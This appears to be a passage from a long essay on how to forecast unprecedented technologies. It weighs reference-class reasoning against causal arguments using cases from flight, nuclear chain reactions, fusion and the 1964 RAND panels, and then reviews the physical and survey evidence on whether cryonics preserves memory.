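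The project improved accuracy in other ways too. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that working in teams and grouping the best performers together both helped during the first two years. The success of the project's best forecasters therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the outside view.

Language models make it easier to change one instruction at a time. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most prompts made almost no difference. Those that mentioned base rates helped slightly, and telling a model to use Bayesian reasoning made its forecasts worse.

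These results are only weak evidence about people. Many of Buehler's students had to work through their own history before it affected their forecasts, but a model may already use base rates without a reminder, which would leave the prompt little to improve. The models tested are also now well behind the best available. The harm from the Bayesian prompt suggests that those models applied Bayes' rule badly, not that the rule is wrong.

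### From homework to unprecedented technology

The forecasters in all of these tests had far more past outcomes to learn from than forecasters of cryonics or advanced AI have. A student has finished dozens of assignments, and Lovallo and colleagues had 40 films. The past cases were also usually close to the new one, as Yudkowsky requires of a genuine reference class. The main exception was the conflicts in Green and Armstrong's study. Analogies helped there, but they helped most when experts had direct experience of something similar, and nobody has direct experience of reviving a cryonics patient.

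Chang and colleagues think the tournaments support the outside view even for events that sceptics call unique, such as Greece leaving the euro. They have some support for this, since people made useful forecasts about a euro exit even though no country had ever left. But the questions had deadlines, and each tournament lasted less than a year. Most political arrangements survive any given few months, so "probably not by then" is a good starting point even for an event with no precedent. That starting point doesn't help with whether anyone will revive a cryonics patient in the next few centuries.

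The deadlines also gave tournament forecasters feedback, because they could see their scores and rankings. Someone who gives cryonics a 5% chance may never learn whether this was reasonable, and can't use the result to adjust the next forecast. Old predictions about technology are a closer comparison in this respect, because at least some have had time to come true or fail.

Choosing a class is also harder outside an experiment. Chang and colleagues give the example of the claim, made before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, so analysts should at least have hesitated before treating the claim as certain. But Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and an analyst who chose the class of countries that had used them would probably have started from a much higher figure.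 We can see more easily that the lower figure was the better guide now that we know the answer.

The experiments give good reason to think that people neglect past experience when planning their own work, and some reason to think that even loose analogies can improve on unaided judgment. They don't show how much weight a base rate deserves when the reference class is small, its similarity to the case at hand is doubtful, and the outcome may be a century away.

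### When "outside view" means something else

Many people who cite these findings are not using reference classes at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made this complaint in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He had earlier summarized the research on superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and had urged others to use the outside view much more. Two years later, he thought the term was doing more harm than good.

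Kokotajlo listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend line, deferring to experts or markets, averaging several methods, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. His lists of outside views and inside views both included the same well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive.

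Kokotajlo didn't object to the methods themselves, but to calling them "the outside view", which gave them the credibility of reference class forecasting. Suppose someone notices that people who expect AI soon are more likely to join a community concerned about AI, and so adds ten years to their own forecast. They may call this correcting for bias with the outside view, even though they chose the ten years by intuition and may have ignored biases in the other direction. The students in Buehler's experiment, by contrast, corrected their optimism by looking at their own past assignments. Kokotajlo recommended that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using. After a point from Yudkowsky, he added that a comparison with a few loosely similar cases should be called an analogy.

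Two LessWrong users who later reviewed the post disagreed with the recommendation. One argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to give them up. This reviewer had often made better forecasts by remembering to take the outside view in a broad sense, and thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant. The other thought the items on Kokotajlo's lists did have something in common. In this reviewer's view, people taking an outside view look for patterns, while people taking an inside view reason about mechanisms and causes, and it helps to know which kind of argument someone is making.

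Kokotajlo replied that the milder advice was sensible, but he still preferred his own. He didn't deny that the methods might have something in common, but he said no one had shown that it was important for judging how reliable they are.

The second reviewer's distinction is useful for sorting arguments, but it doesn't justify the practice Kokotajlo criticised. The reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's comparison of AI with farming and industry an "outside view" had overstated its strength, and didn't take the label to mean that an argument had scientific support. Buehler's research on students and the Good Judgment Project don't support dismissing cryonics because it sounds strange, or predicting when AI will arrive by extending a line on a graph. Extending a trend line may still be a good way to forecast AI, but the evidence for that has to come from how accurate similar trend lines have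 been.

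## When causal arguments about new technology deserve trust

A causal argument for a new technology usually combines four claims: that the laws of physics permit the technology, that some mechanism would produce it, that the parts of that mechanism work, and that someone will build it. Enthusiasts often have good evidence for one or two of these claims and speak as if it supported the others too.

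Each of the four claims needs different evidence. The easiest way to show that physics permits something is to find an example in nature. To show that a mechanism would produce it, we need a model that has made correct predictions in simpler cases. Only experiments can show whether the parts work, and parts that work separately may fail together. Whether anyone will build it depends on cost, law and competition, and a physicist may know no more about these than anyone else. All four claims have to be true, so the argument can't be more probable than its least probable claim. Forecasters who multiply the four probabilities together face further problems, especially with cryonics.

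We also can't tell when something will happen just from knowing that it is possible. The laws of physics permitted aeroplanes in ancient Rome. To predict when a device will arrive, a forecaster has to know which parts are missing, how hard people are working on them and how quickly that work is progressing.

### Flight and perpetual motion before 1903

At the start of 1903, inventors had been trying and failing for centuries to fly a powered aeroplane and to build a perpetual motion machine. A forecaster who looked only at these records would have given both projects similarly poor odds.

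The causal arguments were different. Birds fly, so heavier-than-air flight is obviously possible, as the commenter CronoDAS pointed out in taw's 2010 thread, *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. By 1903 there was also evidence about parts of the problem. Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896. That same year, Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered model flew more than half a mile. The Wright brothers had tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and learned to steer their gliders, but they still had to add a light enough engine and good propellers.

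A perpetual motion machine would have to do work forever without using up a source of energy, which contradicts the conservation of energy. Some inventors proposed machines that would run on the heat of the sea or the air. That heat does contain energy, but turning it entirely into work with no other effect contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists had formulated both laws by the early 1850s, and better wheels or magnets could not make a machine that violated either one work.

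These laws are generalisations from past observations, so a causal argument also relies on a record. That record covers forces, materials and components, which behave the same way in a new machine as in an old one, so the argument can support a forecast about a machine that nobody has built.

The outside view was right about perpetual motion. The Paris Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would stop examining proposals for such machines, decades before physicists established the conservation of energy. But the same policy applied to flying machines would have ruled out a technology that later worked.

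CronoDAS still thought that most people should be wary of causal arguments. Cranks greatly outnumber inventors like the Wrights, and non-experts often can't tell a well-supported technical argument from a false one. This is a good reason to start with low prior odds. Flight was unusual because anyone could check the most important fact by looking at a bird.

Even the best-informed people could get the date badly wrong. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but they flew two years later.

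### Chain reactions and fusion power

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Szilard soon thought of a way to do it. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, then eight, and so on, with each reaction releasing energy.

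Suppose each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. After n generations, one neutron has become kⁿ neutrons. If k is 2, eighty generations produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, but if k is even slightly below 1, the reaction dies out. The scheme therefore depended on finding a material in which k could reach 1.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and neither worked. In December 1938, he told the Admiralty there was no longer any point in keeping the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. By March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn had detected the extra neutrons that uranium gives off when it splits. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team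 in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

Szilard had the right mechanism nine years early, and he knew exactly what was missing and how to look for it. But he had so little idea of the date from his argument that he was ready to give up just as chemists were finding the answer.

Controlled fusion is a good comparison because experts recorded a forecast with a range of dates. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked a panel of them when various scientific breakthroughs would happen. The median answer for controlled thermonuclear power was 1986, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1980 to 2000. Their summary of the world in 2000 included fusion as a source of energy. No fusion plant supplied electricity in 2000, and none supplies a grid today.

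In some ways, the case for fusion in 1964 was stronger than Szilard's had been thirty years earlier:

| Claim | Szilard's chain reaction, 1934 | Fusion power, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics permits it | No known law against it, but no known example | The Sun and the hydrogen bomb both release fusion energy |
| A mechanism would produce it | Neutrons multiply if k is above 1 | A magnetic field holds hot gas until its nuclei fuse |
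| The parts work | No suitable element known | The gas escapes too quickly |
| Someone will build it | Hardly any money or interest | Several governments are paying for research |

Fusion researchers struggled to control a hot gas, and each improvement exposed new problems. Szilard's chain reaction depended on one fact about nature, which a few months of experiments settled once chemists had pointed to uranium. This probably explains part of the difference, although supporters of fusion also blame a lack of funding. The war sped up work on the chain reaction by giving governments an urgent reason to fund it.

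These two cases show that a sound argument that a technology is possible can come with a very poor forecast of when it will arrive. Two cases are too few to show how often such arguments succeed, especially when they were chosen after their outcomes were known.

### Predictions without dates

*The Outside View's Domain* defends causal arguments with the example of the first Moon landing. Very few arrangements of metal, tubes and fuel will land on the Moon, so engineers must have been able to work out beforehand which ones would. The character who favours the outside view replies that we trust engineers' calculations only because similar calculations have worked many times. This reply is useful because it suggests how to check a causal argument about something new. Even if the device is unprecedented, people have usually used the same method of reasoning before, and we can ask how well it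 has worked.

When nobody understands a process that precisely, the dialogue's defender of causal reasoning would draw even a tentative conclusion only if the evidence about the mechanism is extremely lopsided. He does claim one advantage for arguing about mechanisms, which is that people who disagree about one can look for an observation that would settle the matter. They have nothing to test if they disagree about whether death is more like sleep or a burnt-out candle.

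Later in 2008, Yudkowsky called his own approach to such questions the "weak inside view". He looks for the most drastic changes in underlying causes and describes their consequences in general terms. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, he explained that he tries to understand patterns deeply enough for them to be stable, then projects them forward to make qualitative predictions without specific dates. A forecaster using this method might say that self-improving AI would change the world enormously, but not that it would arrive in 2040.

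Sceptics on LessWrong asked whether this did any better than chance. Hanson also doubted that it did, and wanted a data set listing past questions, what each style of reasoning had suggested at the time, and who turned out to be right. He said he would defer to systematic data.

Yudkowsky had examples but no data set. He thought that Szilard on nuclear détente, and Ted Nelson and Eric Drexler on the rise of the internet, had done better than people who assumed that nothing of the kind would happen, although all three should have been less certain. A commenter called Larks gave counterexamples. People had repeatedly predicted that shortages would stop economic growth, including shortages of coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s. They got some details right, such as that existing coal seams were running low, but the past growth rate was a better guide. Yudkowsky replied that these examples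 might be cherry-picked, though his own might be too.

A qualitative prediction, like one without a date, may never count as wrong. Szilard's idea was easier to evaluate than most because he could test elements one at a time, and each failure made success less likely. Anyone making an undated prediction can make it easier to evaluate by naming in advance a result that would count against it.

### How old technology forecasts turned out

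A few studies have scored old forecasts, which is close to what Hanson wanted, though they seldom separate causal arguments from other methods. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of experts judge the list. The experts rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

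*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about information technology again did better than those about physical effects. One likely reason is that computing power had been getting cheaper at a steady rate for decades, so a forecaster could extend that trend and ask what people would do with the extra power. If so, these successes are evidence for combining a trend with a causal argument, but only weak evidence about causal arguments in fields that have no trend.

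Other scorings have been much less favourable. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that long-term technology forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses would have. That finding depends on how random guessing is defined. A random answer to a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, but there is no obvious equivalent for a forecast like "robots will do many household jobs by 2000". Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2019 review of long-range forecasting, didn't find the study's version of random guessing convincing.

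Muehlhauser looked for systematic scorings of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and thought that all the ones he found, including Kott and Perconti's, had serious limitations. He then commissioned a new study from the researchers behind the Fye paper, but had trouble learning much from that too. Some of the old forecasts were precise enough to score, such as one from 1972 that put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, when the real figure was about 370. But most forecasters hadn't said how confident they were, which matters because getting half of your predictions right is a good result if you were 50% sure of each and a terrible one if you were 90% sure.

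The forecasts also usually lacked a simple baseline for comparison, which matters because anyone can score well by predicting things that are almost certain to happen. The ideal baseline would be a forecast of the same event, made at the same time, either by ordinary educated people or by extending a straight line on a graph. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because even the most prominent studies seem to have had no plan for anyone to check the results.

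The choice of forecasts creates another problem. Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to list prescient forecasts, while people who think it doesn't list embarrassing ones. Scoring every forecast in a book or report avoids this, but the choice of book can still bias the result. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes Kahn and Wiener's work as among the most famous and respected of its kind, so its success rate may be higher than that of a typical book of forecasts.

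Cost forecasts are easier to check. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical models for six energy technologies. One kind of model assumes that a cost will keep falling at its past yearly rate. Another, called Wright's law, assumes that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20, a device that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. The researchers ran the models on data from earlier years and compared the forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

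The models generally did better than the experts. Their ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it. Both methods usually underestimated progress. This result is good evidence against preferring expert judgment when there is a long cost history to extrapolate from. It doesn't help with a device that nobody has built, because there are no cost or production figures to put into the model.

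### The RAND panels of 1964

Gordon and Helmer's study is one of the few old forecasts that covers both machine intelligence and something like cryonics. They carried it out at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, using the *Delphi method*, in which experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. This is meant to let them learn from each other without being swayed by the most famous or persuasive member. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

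For many items, the experts gave the year by which they thought the event was 50% likely to have happened. Gordon and Helmer reported the median year and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. The experts could use any method they liked, so their forecasts don't test causal arguments alone. But most items had few close precedents, and the organisers asked experts who disagreed with the majority for their reasons.

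The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. At least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers replaced this with a more precise question about when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round, they explained that "understand" meant being able to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

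No machine could do this in 1990 or 2000. Some programs could solve particular types of puzzle, but systems that could read and answer a wide range of printed questions with diagrams arrived only in the 2020s. Even now, a machine's IQ score is hard to interpret, because its training data may have included similar questions. The median forecast was therefore at least thirty years too early. The earlier round's range barely included the early 2020s, and the final round's range excluded them. Rewording the question may have caused some of this change, but the greater agreement didn't make the forecast more accurate.

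Agreement increased throughout the study. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. They didn't claim that this agreement made the answers right. The gap was also usually about as long as the time until the median date. If the median was x years away, the quartiles were on average about 2x/3 and 5x/3 years away. For an event with a median date of 2000, this gives quartiles of 1988 and 2024.

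Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90% sure an event would have happened. It was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. At that ratio, the 90% year would have been about 2011 for the IQ machine and about 2004 for fusion. Both years passed without the predicted event, which suggests overconfidence, though two items chosen from a long list can't prove it.

The space forecasts show how much a technology's arrival can depend on whether someone will pay for it. The panel expected a crewed Moon landing by about 1970, which happened in 1969. It also forecast a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. None of these needed new physics. The American government had already committed to the Moon landing, but it cut its space budget afterwards.

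The population panel's forecast is one of the few that can be compared with a simple trend. Its members reasoned about birth control, medicine and food, and expected growth to slow. They forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, 65% more than in 1963. The actual number was about 6.1 billion. If the population had kept growing at 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, it would have reached about 6.4 billion. The panel was right that growth would slow but expected it to happen too soon, so the simple trend came closer.

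Muehlhauser cited several lines from the 1964 report as forecasts too vague to score, including one from its summary of the world in 2000 that predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines." The panel's question about IQ tests was considerably more precise, so someone who scores only the summary of an old report may discard forecasts that the full text makes precise enough to check.

The closest item to cryonics was a long coma that would "permit a form of time travel". The traveller would stay alive throughout, so nobody would have to be revived from legal death. Two of the panels considered the coma, and they seem to have disagreed greatly about when it would be possible. The science panel's chart lists events in order of their median dates, and the coma comes after recording information directly onto the brain, which had a median of 2600. Only the use of telepathy comes later. But Gordon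 and Helmer also include the coma in a list of developments conceivable by 2100, which they limited to items with a median no later than that year, so the space panel was apparently far more hopeful.

Nobody has yet put a person into a coma of this kind, but neither date has arrived, so we can't score either forecast. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, which looks back on the RAND studies and others like them, argues that even a very uncertain forecast can be useful if it helps people distinguish genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The gap of at least five centuries between the two panels' forecasts is useful in this sense because it suggests that neither panel knew enough about the biology to give a meaningful date, and that a better forecast would require finding out what happens to the body and brain during long-term preservation.

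## The physical case for and against cryonics

Unlike the traveller in the RAND panels' long coma, a cryonics patient is legally dead, so the causal argument has to explain why anyone could bring the patient back. It has five premises:

1. Durable physical structures in the brain hold a person's long-term memories and personality.
2. Preservation keeps enough of those structures.
3. The structures don't decay in storage.
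4. Some future technology could repair the tissue, or read the structures and rebuild the mind from them.
5. The result would be the same person, not just someone very similar.

Biologists can gather evidence on the first three premises now. The fourth is about technology that doesn't exist, and the fifth is mostly philosophy.

### Information-theoretic death

Doctors declare someone dead when the heart and breathing have stopped and they can't restart them, or when the brain has permanently stopped working. What counts as permanent depends on the medicine of the day. In 1992, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed *information-theoretic death*, a criterion that doesn't depend on current medicine. It is brain damage so great that no technology could infer the original structure. By analogy, someone patient enough could reconstruct a letter from its shredded strips, but not from its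 scattered ashes.

Suppose two people with different memories suffer the same kind of brain damage. A good enough technology could tell which brain was whose if the damaged brains still differed in ways that depend on those memories, but not if the damage left both in the same state. The amount of visible damage is therefore a poor guide to whether memories could be recovered. The pieces of a smashed vase still hold the information needed to reassemble it, while an erased hard disk looks undamaged even though its data is gone.

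Cryonics depends on this criterion, because existing medicine couldn't save most patients even if they were rewarmed perfectly. But the criterion also makes the argument for cryonics hard to refute, because whatever damage a microscope reveals, a supporter can answer that later technology might make it possible to work out what was there before. A fair test, which nobody can yet carry out on a mammal, would be to teach animals different things, preserve their brains, and see whether someone who doesn't know which animal is which can tell from the tissue what each one learned.

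### Where the brain keeps memories

Long-term memory can't depend on continuous electrical activity in the brain. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until that activity stops, halt the circulation while they operate, and then rewarm the patient, whose old memories survive. Such cooling can also happen by accident. Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?* describes Anna Bågenholm, a radiologist who was trapped in a freezing Norwegian stream for over an hour in 1999. Her temperature fell to about 13 °C, and she made a near-full recovery.

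*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes other evidence that memories are stored in a lasting structure. Drugs that stop the brain from making new proteins disrupt a memory if an animal gets them around the time of learning, but giving them six or more days later has no effect on recall. Since 2012, experimenters have also triggered, erased and linked particular memories by acting on selected neurons.

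The usual candidate for the structure is the pattern of synapses, the connections between neurons. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a memory resides in a group of neurons whose connections grew stronger because the neurons were active together (Poo, *What is memory?*, 2016). Most studies support some role for synapses, but Abraham, Jones and Glanzman thought conclusive evidence was still missing (*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, 2019).

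Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, which are tiny bumps on neurons. Cooling the hippocampus, a region important for memory, makes the spines on its mature neurons disappear, and they grow back in the same places on warming, so something else must preserve the information about where they belong. This is encouraging for cryonics because it suggests that memories can survive the loss of some visible structure. But it also means that a brain could look well preserved under a microscope and still lack whatever the memories depend on.

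### From cardiac arrest to storage

*A Controversial Cryonics Procedure Could Finally Make Immortality Possible* (2026) describes the unusually well-prepared preservation of Stephen Coles, a UCLA professor who studied ageing. Coles moved to a hospice in Arizona to be near the team that would preserve him. When he died at about 10 a.m. one day in December 2014, the team restarted his breathing and circulation with a machine, injected drugs to prevent clotting, cooled him in ice water and replaced his blood with an organ preservation solution. At Alcor, surgeons removed his head, pumped cryoprotectants (chemicals that prevent ice) through it, and took out the brain. By dinnertime, his brain was in storage at −140 °C.

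Each stage can damage the brain. A dying person's brain may be short of oxygen for days before the heart stops. Afterwards the cells run out of energy, swell and begin to break down, though this takes longer than people often assume. Vrselja and colleagues (2019) restored circulation and some cell functions, including spontaneous activity at synapses, in pig brains up to four hours after death, but brain-wide electrical activity did not return.

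Clots and swelling are a more urgent problem because they block the small blood vessels, which keeps anything the team pumps in from reaching the tissue beyond them. Researchers at Nectome, an American brain preservation company, found in pigs that they had to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026). Chest compressions and anti-clotting drugs, which Coles received, are meant to give the team more time, but someone who dies alone gets neither.

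Where the cryoprotectant doesn't reach, water freezes, and the growing ice crystals crush and tear cells. *Principles of Cryopreservation by Vitrification* (Fahy and Wowk, 2015) explains that vitrification eliminates this injury, but it does so only in tissue that has absorbed enough cryoprotectant. *Decompacting Identity*, an essay on imaging frozen brains, reports that large amounts of ice still form in today's patients.

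The cryoprotectants are also harmful, because they are toxic at high concentrations and shrink the brain. The brain shrinks because water leaves through the walls of its blood vessels faster than the chemicals get in. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) reports that mouse brains gradually loaded with cryoprotectant shrank to 44.5% of their normal mass and no longer responded to stimulation.

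Glass can crack when its parts cool and contract at different rates. *Decompacting Identity* reports that animals preserved by an older method had cracks so large that researchers couldn't pump fixative through the bodies afterwards. A clean crack may destroy less information than ice or decay, because the two faces could show what used to be joined. Storage at −140 °C, as in Coles's case, puts less stress on the glass than storage at −196 °C.

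The third premise, that stored tissue doesn't decay, is the strongest of the five. The rate of a chemical reaction is roughly proportional to

exp(−E / RT)

where E is the energy the molecules need in order to react, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. For a reaction with E = 50 kJ per mole, a plausible value for many reactions in living tissue, one second's worth of change at body temperature would take about 5,000 years at −140 °C. At −196 °C it would take far longer than the age of the universe. The formula is only approximate in glass, where molecules can hardly move at all, and it leaves out slow damage from background radiation. But the main danger to a stored patient is that someone stops supplying liquid nitrogen.

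### Experiments on preserved structure

The best evidence for the second premise comes from a method that kills every cell. In 2015, Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published *aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation*. IBTimes UK's *Cryogenically frozen rabbit brain returned 'near-perfectly' from preservation* reports that they pumped glutaraldehyde, a fixative that ties proteins together and holds them in place, through the brains of rabbits and pigs, and then slowly added cryoprotectant. They could add it slowly because fixed tissue doesn't decay in the meantime.

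McIntyre entered the method for two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation. The larger prize required preserving the *connectome*, the complete pattern of connections, of a whole large mammal's brain in a form that could last for more than 100 years, according to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*. The foundation's president, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, watched the rabbit test. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* reports that he saw the brain go into storage at −135 °C and come out the next day as solid glass, and then followed the tissue through to the microscope.

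Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist, judged the entry. *Small Mammalian Brain Prize Winner!* (Cerullo, 2016) reports that they found well-preserved cell membranes, synapses and the small packets of signalling chemicals inside the synapses. The rabbit won the small-mammal prize in 2016, and a pig brain won the large-mammal prize in 2018. The judges looked at samples from across each brain, but nobody traced a whole connectome. The rabbit was also alive when the fixative went in, so its brain had never gone without oxygen.

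Nectome has since tried to achieve the same quality of preservation after death. Its researchers inserted a tube into a pig's heart about 10 minutes after cardiac arrest, flushed out the blood and pumped in the preservation solutions, according to a press report reposted as *Huge leap for brain preservation*. Future Timeline (2026) describes the brain's fine structure as remarkably intact, but notes that the work is not yet peer-reviewed.

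The procedure is for terminally ill people who choose when to die with a doctor's help. Nectome wants to offer it in Oregon, according to a Shafaq News report on the experiment. The biologist João Pedro de Magalhães told reporters that he sees it as a way to keep tissue for research, not as a route to immortality. The same report says the company cooled the pig brain to −32 °C. At that temperature, the reaction in the example above would run only about 260 times more slowly than in a living body, so the fixative has to do most of the preserving.

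A human brain is also much harder to fill with chemicals than a rabbit's. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* describes soaking fixed human brains in cryoprotectant instead of delivering it through the blood vessels. The cryoprotectant took about 10 months to spread evenly, and brains taken out too early showed apparent ice damage.

Most cryonics patients have been preserved without fixative, so the aldehyde results are weak evidence about how well they were preserved. In January 2026, Fahy's group released a preprint with more relevant evidence. According to its abstract, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, the fine structure of whole rabbit brains can survive vitrification without fixation.

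The group also examined small pieces of one man's brain after four years in storage. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before his legal death, and another three hours passed before anyone pumped in cryoprotectant, according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on the preprint. Under an electron microscope, the pieces were severely shrunken but contained recognisable synapses and showed no obvious ice damage. The researchers rehydrated other pieces but examined them only with a light microscope, and *Honey, I shrunk the brain* points out that nobody can tell from those images whether the connections are traceable. The pieces had gone straight into liquid nitrogen, which cools a small sample much faster than a whole brain, so they may have avoided the ice that would form deep inside a patient's head.

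### Experiments on restored function

A brain can keep its structure without being able to work again. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and perhaps reviving people, predicts that researchers will be able to preserve the structure of whole brains well long before they can restore living function. They have already restored some function in smaller pieces of tissue.

German and colleagues cut slices 0.35 mm thick from the brains of adult mice, vitrified them, kept them cold for 10 minutes to 7 days, and rewarmed them. Fresh slices used 173 picomoles of oxygen per minute, and vitrified slices used 131. Slices that received the vitrification chemicals but no deep cooling used 135, so the chemicals caused nearly all of the loss.

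The researchers then tested *long-term potentiation*, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection after a burst of stimulation, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. About an hour after the burst, responses were at 158% of their original strength in fresh slices and 138% in vitrified ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices per group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

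Researchers have vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and stored them at −140 °C for up to eight days. Only one attempt in three produced usable tissue. In slices from those brains, potentiation was about the same as in fresh tissue.

This result is impressive because it shows that brain tissue can work again after all molecular movement has effectively stopped. But the slices last only 10 to 15 hours, and German told Nautilus that his team had not brought any brain back to consciousness. Potentiation shows that the tissue could still strengthen its connections, but not that it had kept the connections that held the mouse's memories. The closest thing to a memory test was done in a much simpler animal, *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. In 2015, Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that the worms still responded to a smell they had learned before being vitrified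 and revived.

Size is a serious obstacle. The time the centre of an object takes to warm or cool grows with the square of the object's width, so a brain ten times as wide takes about 100 times as long to cool. Slow cooling and warming give ice more time to form, and the obvious remedy is more cryoprotectant. German and colleagues found that a 65% solution, stronger than their standard 59%, prevented ice even when they warmed the slices slowly, but it cut oxygen use to less than half that of fresh tissue. They warn that their methods are already close to the limit on tissue size, and that experiments on healthy mice killed in a laboratory don't show what happens to the brain of a dying person.

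Research has gone further with organs other than the brain. Nautilus reports that a group at the University of Minnesota transplanted vitrified rat kidneys in 2023 and that the kidneys functioned normally. This makes it more plausible that large organs will eventually survive vitrification. But a kidney can lose many cells and still work after it heals, while a brain that healed by growing new connections at random might not preserve the person.

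### What neuroscientists and doctors think

In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed surveys to 305 researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory and to 4,125 people listed in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference. Of these, 312 responded and 230 finished. About 70% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in neurons' connections and their strengths. About 46% thought someone could in theory read a specific memory from a perfect snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, and 32% disagreed.

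The researchers then asked respondents to imagine that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had worked perfectly on an animal's brain, and to estimate the probability that the brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". They also asked whether anyone could in theory build a *whole brain emulation*, a digital version that behaves like the original, from the preserved brain.

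| What would be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| Emulation, using recordings of brain activity from other animals of the species | 40% |
| Emulation, using recordings from the same animal before preservation | 62% |

Few respondents held the median view on decoding. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the field seems to be split between people who think structure is probably enough and people who think it almost certainly isn't. The first two medians are also suspiciously close, because reproducing an animal's memories takes much more information than decoding a few of them. Perhaps many respondents thought that structure would preserve either nearly everything or nothing, or weren't thinking about the numbers very precisely.

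The memory specialists gave a median of 30% for decoding, compared with 50% for the conference group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but only 33 specialists responded. Response rates were low, at 12% and 7%, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract cryonics enthusiasts in particular. Emil Kendziorra, who co-wrote the survey, runs a cryonics company.

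Doctors were more sceptical. McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 American physicians, who gave a median probability of 25.5% that ideal preservation could keep enough information for revival. Most doctors know little about how the brain stores memories, so their answers are weaker evidence about the biology. Their views matter more for what happens in practice, and about 71% supported prescribing anti-clotting drugs to dying patients to improve preservation, which would help with one of the main causes of damage.

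Neither survey's figures apply to most existing cryonics patients, whose preservation was far from ideal.

### Does a preserved brain leave out something essential?

Preservation stops the brain's activity and lets its electrical and chemical gradients run down. Almost half of the neuroscientists thought that reading a memory might also require measurements of changing brain activity. Supporters of cryonics reply that patients keep their memories after surgeons cool them enough to stop this activity. The reply is good for a brain that doctors could repair and restart, because its own cells would produce the activity again. It is less convincing for a chemically fixed brain, because someone would have to work out from the structure alone how every cell used to behave, and the surgical cases don't show that anyone could.

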